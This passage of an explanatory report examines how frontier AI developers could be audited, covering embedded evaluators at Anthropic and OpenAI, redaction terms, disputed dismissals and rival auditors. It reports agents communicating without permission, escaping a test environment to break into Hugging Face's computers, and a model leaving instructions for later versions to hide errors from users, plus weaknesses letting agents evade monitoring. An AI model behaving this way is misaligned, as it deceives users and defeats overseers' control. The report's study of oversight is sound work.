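Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to announce in advance what it must complete before the next major step, such as resolving certain incidents. They call unresolved problems that a company carries into the next generation "review debt". They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, but the two clocks would show when the company was under pressure to break its own rule.

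An incident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests why this could matter. In May, its engineers noticed that some AI agents under test were communicating without permission, but nobody understood how serious this was until an audit in July. One incident doesn't show how long checking usually takes, but two months is a long time when agents can act within minutes.

Both clocks would be easy to manipulate. A developer could claim that training began late, or a team could finish quickly by asking easy questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw records. They also warn that a review's length doesn't necessarily show its quality, so the figures measure pressure, not safety. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Nobody has yet tested whether publishing the clock readings would change what a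 developer does.

### One week before the release

The auditor who found the hospital flaw has different options under each design.

Under the private audit plan, an auditor who finds a fault in a model tells the company, which can correct any errors of fact. Her report then goes to the board with a recommendation to repair the fault. The directors may postpone the release, especially if an insurer or a government customer insists on a good audit. They may also release the model on time and repair it a month later. If they do, the auditor can withhold a favourable conclusion, but she can't stop the release.

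An embedded evaluator might have heard about the problem from the engineers sooner. She could warn more people inside the company, and perhaps the public, but she would have no more power over the release.

A supervisor under Rosenbacke and colleagues' contract could block it if enough developers had signed and the model was above the listed level of capability. If the model fell just below that level, the supervisor could do no more than the embedded evaluator. The time limits would also matter a great deal. If the senior manager had two days to respond and the board had three, the independent body would have only two days left. For cases like this, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a quick appeal for the company. Anyone who overrode the stop would have to publish a reason.

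A government supervisor like the one Wills describes could order a month's delay, and the company could not avoid it by cancelling a contract. But she might hesitate, because she would take the blame if the flaw turned out to be trivial.

Public testers with access to the model's internals might be more likely to find the flaw. But Stein and colleagues don't analyze enforcement, so a government that followed their advice would still have to decide who could act on the finding.

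In a regulatory market, developers pay private supervisors who are licensed by the government. A supervisor who objects to a flaw may lose the developer's fees to a competitor the next year, but if she stays silent, the government may later discover the flaw and revoke her licence. She will object only if the loss of the licence, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is greater than the fees she would keep by staying silent. That chance could be small for a flaw that might never cause visible harm.

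A mistaken audit report may embarrass the company, but a mistaken stop order deprives every user of the model for a month. The power to stop a model therefore requires a higher standard of evidence than the power to issue a warning, and a faster way to correct mistakes.

### Who reviews the checker?

Supervisors who work with a company for a long time can come to share its views. Common precautions in banking include moving supervisors to a different institution at least every five years and making them wait before they take a job with a company they supervised. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a record of every time a supervisor decided not to act. With such a record at Credit Suisse, someone would have had to explain each year why a stronger measure was unnecessary.

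Their independent body would start with a narrower job, judging whether companies had given proper public answers about who could stop a dangerous project. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, none of them from an organisation it was judging. It would need at least five contributors, because none could provide more than 20 per cent of its money. Only the other members could remove a member. This would protect members from the companies, but it could also lead them to protect one another, as the Carthaginian judges did. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say who would appoint the first members. They accept that there is "no last checker, only the next one", and would have the body publish its own mistakes and dissolve after two years if nobody took part.

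Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. To test an audit, it could have a second team repeat the work with the same access, much as engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. This would expose skipped tests or hidden results, but not a mistake that both teams made.

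The American board's history shows why such checks have to come as a surprise. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Its staff then went back and improved the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating by its auditors on training exams, including some on ethics.

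## What can the outside evaluators now inside AI companies see, say and stop?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match him, and said that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acted on Amodei's promise on 15 October, when it announced an agreement with the evaluator METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

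No law set the terms, so the companies and the evaluators negotiated them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. A company's training methods may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of whether its model is dangerous, so it is hard to protect the secret without hiding that evidence.

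### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how companies manage the risks. Six of its staff now have office space and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may tell these evaluators whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could pass on architectural details, but says it generally tries to share those when a question depends on them.

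METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can make METR remove information only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. Readers can therefore learn when something is missing, and Anthropic would be embarrassed if it removed a passage merely for being unflattering.

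Binding agreements cover the six, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. This protects the company's secrets, but it also prevents colleagues who know Anthropic well from catching the team's mistakes.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of removals. Anthropic is also arranging tests with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

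Anthropic says anyone who evaluates a leading model needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio's terms do not meet the last condition. Caution about biological weapons is reasonable, because a careless sentence could help someone build one, but Anthropic could guard against that by removing only the dangerous details. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives a new evaluator a chance to earn trust, but also a reason not to offend the company before it decides.

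### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a separate task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

Apollo will send a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The worry has some basis in experience. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report, OpenAI had found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo will test four claims:

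- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- a model's reasoning would give it away if it tried

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. METR can choose its priorities and methods, but only within that run and the access limits it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have also agreed in outline on another test of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

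Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will monitor training and help correct faults, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a firm that helps repair a model during training would be partly reviewing its own work if it later judged that model's safety.

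| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems seen | Internal tools roughly on a par with risk staff; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, monitoring records, part of the source code | METR: samples and records from one training run. Transluce: approved models and safety documents. Goodfire: model internals |
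| Freedom to talk to staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before serious talks with others | Transluce: pre-approved researchers. METR and Goodfire: not announced |
| Duration | Not announced | Four months, start date not announced | Not announced |
| Payment | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Not announced | METR takes no fee for risk assessments; others not announced |
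| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | Allowed after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information; right to dispute not announced |
| Stop authority | None announced | None announced | None announced |

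### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo has accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a manager made an alarm less sensitive because it kept interrupting a training run. Apollo can search the monitoring records for the change and, if it finds it, publish that finding without OpenAI's confirmation. But the records may show only that someone adjusted the alarm, not why. Apollo would then need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the manager's reason, which would matter most to anyone judging the company's conduct.

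The rule sensibly guards against false charges of the kind the Athenians tried to discourage with fines, since engineers can misremember or repeat gossip. Auditors also normally ask a company to reply to a finding, but they then publish the finding with any denial beside it. OpenAI can instead keep this kind of finding out of the report by declining to confirm it.

Readers learn less from a refusal if OpenAI refuses often. Suppose Apollo submits 100 statements, 20 of which would damage the company. If OpenAI refuses all 20 and also 8 harmless ones, about 71 per cent of its refusals will conceal something damaging, and readers should be suspicious. If it refuses all 20 and 40 harmless ones, that share falls to a third. A company can therefore claim confidentiality so often that readers can learn almost nothing from its refusals.

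A request for attestation may also reveal a source to the company. If only three people knew about the alarm, OpenAI could guess which of them had spoken to Apollo, even if Apollo named no one.

### Is this employee-like access?

Critics said that OpenAI had promised much more in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

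This omission is serious because an evaluator who sees only the documents she asks for has to know what to ask for. At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper could follow a suspicion through the company's accounts without getting approval for each person she wanted to question.

Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator and in many cases could approve members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but a footnote by OpenAI supports part of the complaint. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said in that proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

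OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and get official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

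Her defence is plausible for a narrow question. An evaluator checking whether one training run rewarded deception may need that run's records much more than the company's chat messages. But an evaluator limited to a narrow question cannot follow a problem into another part of the company, and Altman's promise was about access in general. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also calls for independent assessments. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements with the four firms may satisfy the Accord, but thinks they fall short of what Altman said in September. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators and hopes the programme will lead to fuller access.

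OpenAI's terms improve on its earlier practice in one respect, because Apollo will be able to explain how removing material affects its conclusions. In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

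### Three dismissals

OpenAI's relations with its evaluators had become the subject of a public dispute before it signed these agreements. On 8 October three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had dismissed them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside inquiry into an attack by the company's agents that summer.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.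 He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI also told the newspaper that their misconduct went further. The company did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and may have good reasons not to describe the secrets.

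The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. They said that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. METR was still among the four evaluators in November, but Korbak called the new terms a quiet retreat from an "awkward overpromise".

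Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees now know that talking to an evaluator can contribute to a dismissal, and they may not know which conversations are allowed. A written list of approved people and subjects could protect the engineers on it, who could show that they had permission to talk. It would not protect an engineer outside the list who had seen something wrong, because she would have to tell the company before she was allowed to discuss it with Apollo.

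### What METR's reviews have found

Outside testing at these companies began before the embedded teams arrived. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. METR took part in some of that work, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that it had only informal arrangements with the companies and could not yet count on continued access.

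METR moved closer to auditing in 2025, when it began to review Anthropic's claims about its own risks. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models causing a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read drafts with and without the confidential passages, then asked for more evidence. Both the company's report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR (2025) concluded that Anthropic was justified, on balance, in removing those passages from the public version.

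An outside reader could not have reached that conclusion, because only someone who has seen the missing passages can judge whether they needed to be secret. The reviewers still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and their methods would not have worked against a company that set out to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues accept the same limit for their two lower levels of assurance.

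METR has made its later reviews more systematic. When it examined the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) set out four criteria for judging removals. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research, METR assessed whether Anthropic had clearly explained its evidence for each major claim, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. Separating these questions is useful because a company can reach a correct conclusion by a weak argument and then rely on the same argument when it no longer holds. METR also used some non-public evidence, and did not assess whether Anthropic should have left all of it out of its report.

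METR published reviews of two more sections of Anthropic's reports on 20 October and 5 November, after the embedded team's arrival became public. By late November, METR had listed no separate report by that team. Apollo and OpenAI had not announced when their four months would begin, so it is too early to judge the new agreements by their results.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

The most important outside investigation so far concerned an attack in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents left the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's computers to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and two METR staff members worked on the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

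METR published their report on 26 August, covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In the post quoted by The Indian Express, Korbak credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. The public therefore did not have to rely entirely on the account of the company responsible. METR's *Featured Research* lists the inquiry among its risk assessments, for which METR accepts no payment.

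But the investigators worked under severe limits. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often left out important details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said the field lacked good methods for understanding what many agents do when they work together.

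These admissions make the report's findings easier to trust, since people trying to impress a client would have left the admissions out. They also mean that the investigators may have missed something important in the material nobody read closely. More days on site would have helped, but the investigators would still be short of good methods even if OpenAI gave them access to every file.

The pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring, held the same summer, led to more immediate improvements. Its two researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An evaluator with no formal power can therefore get a fault fixed when the company also wants to fix it. OpenAI had little reason to keep a faulty monitor. A finding that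 required it to delay a profitable release would be a much harder test of the evaluators' influence.

### Six people inside a company

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is a lot for a small non-profit, but it has to fund research, investigations and reviews at several companies. Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, and the contributions they suggest imply that a leading company invests $20 billion to $100 billion in general-purpose AI. The $71 million is less than half a per cent of the lower figure.

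According to ITPro, OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and price the use of their models. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would spend $71 million in about four months.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs complained in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have bigger teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow established procedures. Employee-level access also gives the six as much to read as an employee has, and they must design their own tests too. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

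A small team can do useful work if it chooses well what to examine. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions about risk, handles ten of them badly, and the team examines 20 at random. The team has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one bad decision, and finding one would justify a closer look. If the company makes only one bad decision, the chance of finding it is one in ten. A team of six is therefore much better able to discover that a company is generally careless than to find a single dangerous mistake, unless an employee tells the team where to look.

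The companies also have some reason to fear for their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. As evaluators learn more about several competing developers, they will become more attractive targets, and they have much less money than the developers to spend on security.

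### What can they do after a bad finding?

Of the things a check needs, the agreements mainly provide information. METR's team at Anthropic can explore widely, while OpenAI's evaluators can look deeply into subjects that OpenAI has helped to select. Both companies choose their own evaluators, just as the factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the trial took that choice away.

METR refuses fees from the companies it studies, which removes the most obvious reason to be lenient. But it accepts free access and tokens from them, and it could not do this work without access. A company could respond to a harsh report by shutting METR out. A promise of several years' access, whatever the evaluators reported, would reduce that pressure, but neither company has announced one.

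The evaluators' standard is also incomplete. METR judges whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claims, and Apollo will test four specific claims about OpenAI's models. This is much better than asking whether a company seems careful. But evidence that a risk is low doesn't settle whether it is low enough to accept on behalf of people outside the company, and for now the companies decide that themselves.

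Answerability is weaker. Anthropic's employees can answer METR's questions, but neither company has announced a duty to reply to a finding by a fixed date or to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation. Bovens would count the publicity from an evaluator's published warning as a possible consequence, since customers, investors or officials may react to it. Their reaction would depend on how much of the evidence the company had let them see.

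None of the announced terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. If METR's team found a dangerous flaw a week before a release, it could warn Anthropic's staff and publish its opinion, but the company could release the model anyway. Publication also has to be quick, because a review that appears after the next model is released can change only what the company does with later models. METR's review of the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October, four weeks after METR published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR had, however, examined that newer model before its release.

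## Who could act as a rival auditor of AI developers and their systems?

METR and Apollo work inside AI companies by invitation, and a company that disliked their reports could stop inviting them. A rival auditor would have its own reasons to look for faults. Several groups could take this role, though their knowledge and motives differ greatly.

| Possible auditor | What it knows | Gain from exposing a fault | Gain from hiding one | Who would judge the charge |
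|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developer | How to test such models, but little about the other company's decisions | Customers, staff, investors | No retaliation, less regulation | Customers and the press, for now |
| Rival state | What its inspectors and satellites can see | Security | Good relations, secret sources | No court that both sides accept |
| Employee | The decisions themselves | A clear conscience, sometimes a reward | Salary, shares, friendships | Board, regulator or court |
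| Citizens chosen by lot | What others show them | Safety, shared with everyone | Very little | They would be the judges |
| Another AI system | What its operator gives it | Whatever its training rewards | Whatever its training rewards | A person, or another system |

### Competing developers

Companies that build frontier models are among the outsiders who know the most about testing a competitor's model. A company that exposed a serious fault in a competitor's model might also win some of that competitor's customers. In November 2026, developers still did much of the testing of frontier models internally, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

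In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic reported its results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's paid developer API. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models to keep them from interrupting the tests.

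In the largest test, an AI agent built on Claude played the user in invented situations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude scored more than 1,000 of these conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned". It judged o3 at least as good as its own models on most tests, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with dangerous requests, including those for bomb recipes and plans for terrorist attacks. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 moved a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments because they would roughly triple the adviser's fees. Every model except o3 was too ready to flatter or agree with users.

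OpenAI (2025) published its results on the same day, 27 August. Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into ignoring their safeguards. They refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to test whether models invent facts.

Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that it was not simply trying to embarrass a competitor. But each company knew the other was about to publish, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. That gave each a chance to correct errors and a reason to soften its criticism of the other.

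Bowman and colleagues also admit that their software was built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of the conversations. A less scrupulous competitor could have presented those mistakes as faults in OpenAI's models, and a reader could not easily have told whether the models or the software caused them.

The exercise could not have stopped a release, since all the models were already public. OpenAI had launched a newer one, GPT-5, before the results appeared. The companies also had too little access to find a deliberately hidden fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal. Auditors found the goal only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. A team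 that could only put questions to the model failed to find it.

OpenAI said in its report that AI companies should continue to "hold each other accountable", and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more safety-testing of rival models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because such exercises take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would be easier to expand.

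The two companies later came close to a second agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), cooperation that may be useful but is not an audit.

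A developer can sometimes test a competitor's models without an agreement. In summer 2026 Anthropic looked for harmful behaviour in its own models and in those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This is closer to a rival audit, because the company being tested does not choose the questions. However, that company can still cut off a competitor that buys access to its models. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. It promised to keep access open for safety tests.

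Deeper access would be much harder to arrange. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about their trade secrets, discussed having employees watch outside evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Companies with these fears are unlikely to let a competitor's engineers work inside their offices.

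Competitors may also prefer to keep quiet about one another, even without an agreement to do so. Suppose a company would gain 50 in new business by exposing a rival's fault, but would lose 50 when the rival responded with a disclosure of its own. Every developer would also lose 20 because the scandal reduced public trust. The company would lose 20 overall by speaking, so it would stay silent.

Competition law limits explicit agreements between companies. They can defend exchanging test results more easily than promising to delay their products together, because a joint delay might deprive customers of something better. But technical cooperation can also hide an agreement to do less than the companies could. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than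 the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the arrangement. An AI regulator could offer a similar incentive by being more lenient with the first developer to report a shared safety failure.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators have inspected one another for decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to set standards and inspect their plants, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March.

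A typical inspection team has about twenty people, including staff on loan from other operators, and spends around two weeks at a plant. The team watches people work, which makes it harder for the plant to pass with good paperwork alone. The institute grades the plant and keeps the detailed report confidential, but tells the chief executives of the other operators how the plant did. Executives dislike hearing in front of their peers that they run a bad plant. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premium.

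The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on this system *Hostages of Each Other*. Each operator knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so it gained from finding a neighbour's fault early but not from announcing it.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows that peer pressure could work but could take years. The institute's inspectors understood the plant's problems, and the institute had criticised it privately for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the federal regulator used its power to close the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, the institute sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

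AI developers share some of the same incentives, since one company's disaster could lead to strict laws for all of them. But most American electricity companies had local monopolies in 1979, so an operator lost no customers when it taught another to run a safer plant. An AI developer that explains how it fixed a dangerous fault may help a competitor release a better product. Reactors also do roughly the same thing from year to year, whereas AI inspectors would have to keep revising their tests. Peer inspectors can miss serious problems even on familiar equipment. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed.

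### Rival states

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can check each other. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first gave each other lists of the missiles to be destroyed and where they were kept. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned later to confirm that the bases had closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

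Votkinsk was a difficult case because the plant there made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The Americans measured large shipments as they left and X-rayed part of the missile canisters, which let them tell the two types apart without seeing the whole design.

The inspections worked because a missile is large, takes time to build and is useless once cut up. Both countries also had satellites that could cast doubt on a false list. If one country obstructed inspectors, the other could retaliate by refusing access to its own sites.

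The two governments discussed disputes in a joint commission, without a neutral judge, and either could leave the treaty. The inspections ended in 2001. About ten years later, American officials reportedly began to suspect Russia of testing a banned missile, but they did not accuse it publicly until 2014. The delay suggests that even an adversary may stay silent for diplomatic reasons or to protect its sources. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

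An AI model is a file that its owner can copy onto a disk and take elsewhere, so watching a country destroy one copy proves very little. The largest data centres are easier to find because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling, but satellite images cannot show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would need records from the computers themselves. Those records might reveal how to build the model, whereas the length of a missile reveals little about how to make one. A rule about the number of chips in a building would therefore be much easier to check than a rule about what a model can do.

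Another possible auditor is a rival branch of the same government. The Foundation for American Innovation worries that officials could pressure a developer to make a model secretly loyal to the president, or that a developer might do so to please them. The federal agencies that test models belong to the executive branch, which also buys the models and grants export licences for AI chips. The foundation wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, or a new body like it, to test the models that government staff use. Congress has a reason to expose a model that serves the president at Congress's expense, though that reason is weaker when the president's party controls Congress.

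### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that competitors and foreign inspectors are unlikely to see, such as whether a manager ignored a failed test. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them and auditors 10 per cent. In health care, where someone who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent.

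An employee of an AI developer usually has more to gain from staying silent than from speaking up. Part of her pay may be in shares that would lose value in a scandal, and she may have trouble finding another job in a small industry. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that, after the dismissals of October 2026, one of the three researchers wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account.

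Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of AI developers from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing in response.

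The protection does not cover an engineer in another department who happens to notice a problem, and outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients. An engineer who warns METR may therefore have less protection than one who warns the attorney general, even if METR would understand the warning better.

Employees can also be wrong, or angry about something else. A confidential report to a regulator that can examine the records is fairer to the company than a rumour online, much as Machiavelli preferred accusation to slander. But the regulator may take months to respond. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a faster method from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish her for it. Stopping a large training run by mistake could be far more expensive than losing a few minutes of car production, so a developer might let any employee start a short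 pause but require someone else to extend it.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A panel of ordinary citizens could act as a jury, hearing charges against a developer brought by competitors, employees or professional evaluators. The panel would not investigate the developer itself, since its members would know almost nothing about the company at first. Like the members of McCormick's proposed tribunate, they would serve briefly and be hard to win over in advance, and they would have no industry career to protect.

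A British experiment in 2019 suggests that ordinary people can judge some questions about AI, despite the usual objection that they do not understand it. Researchers brought together two juries of eighteen people, selected to resemble the wider population, for five days each. The jurors heard from experts and considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or better at explaining its decisions. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations for hiring and criminal justice.

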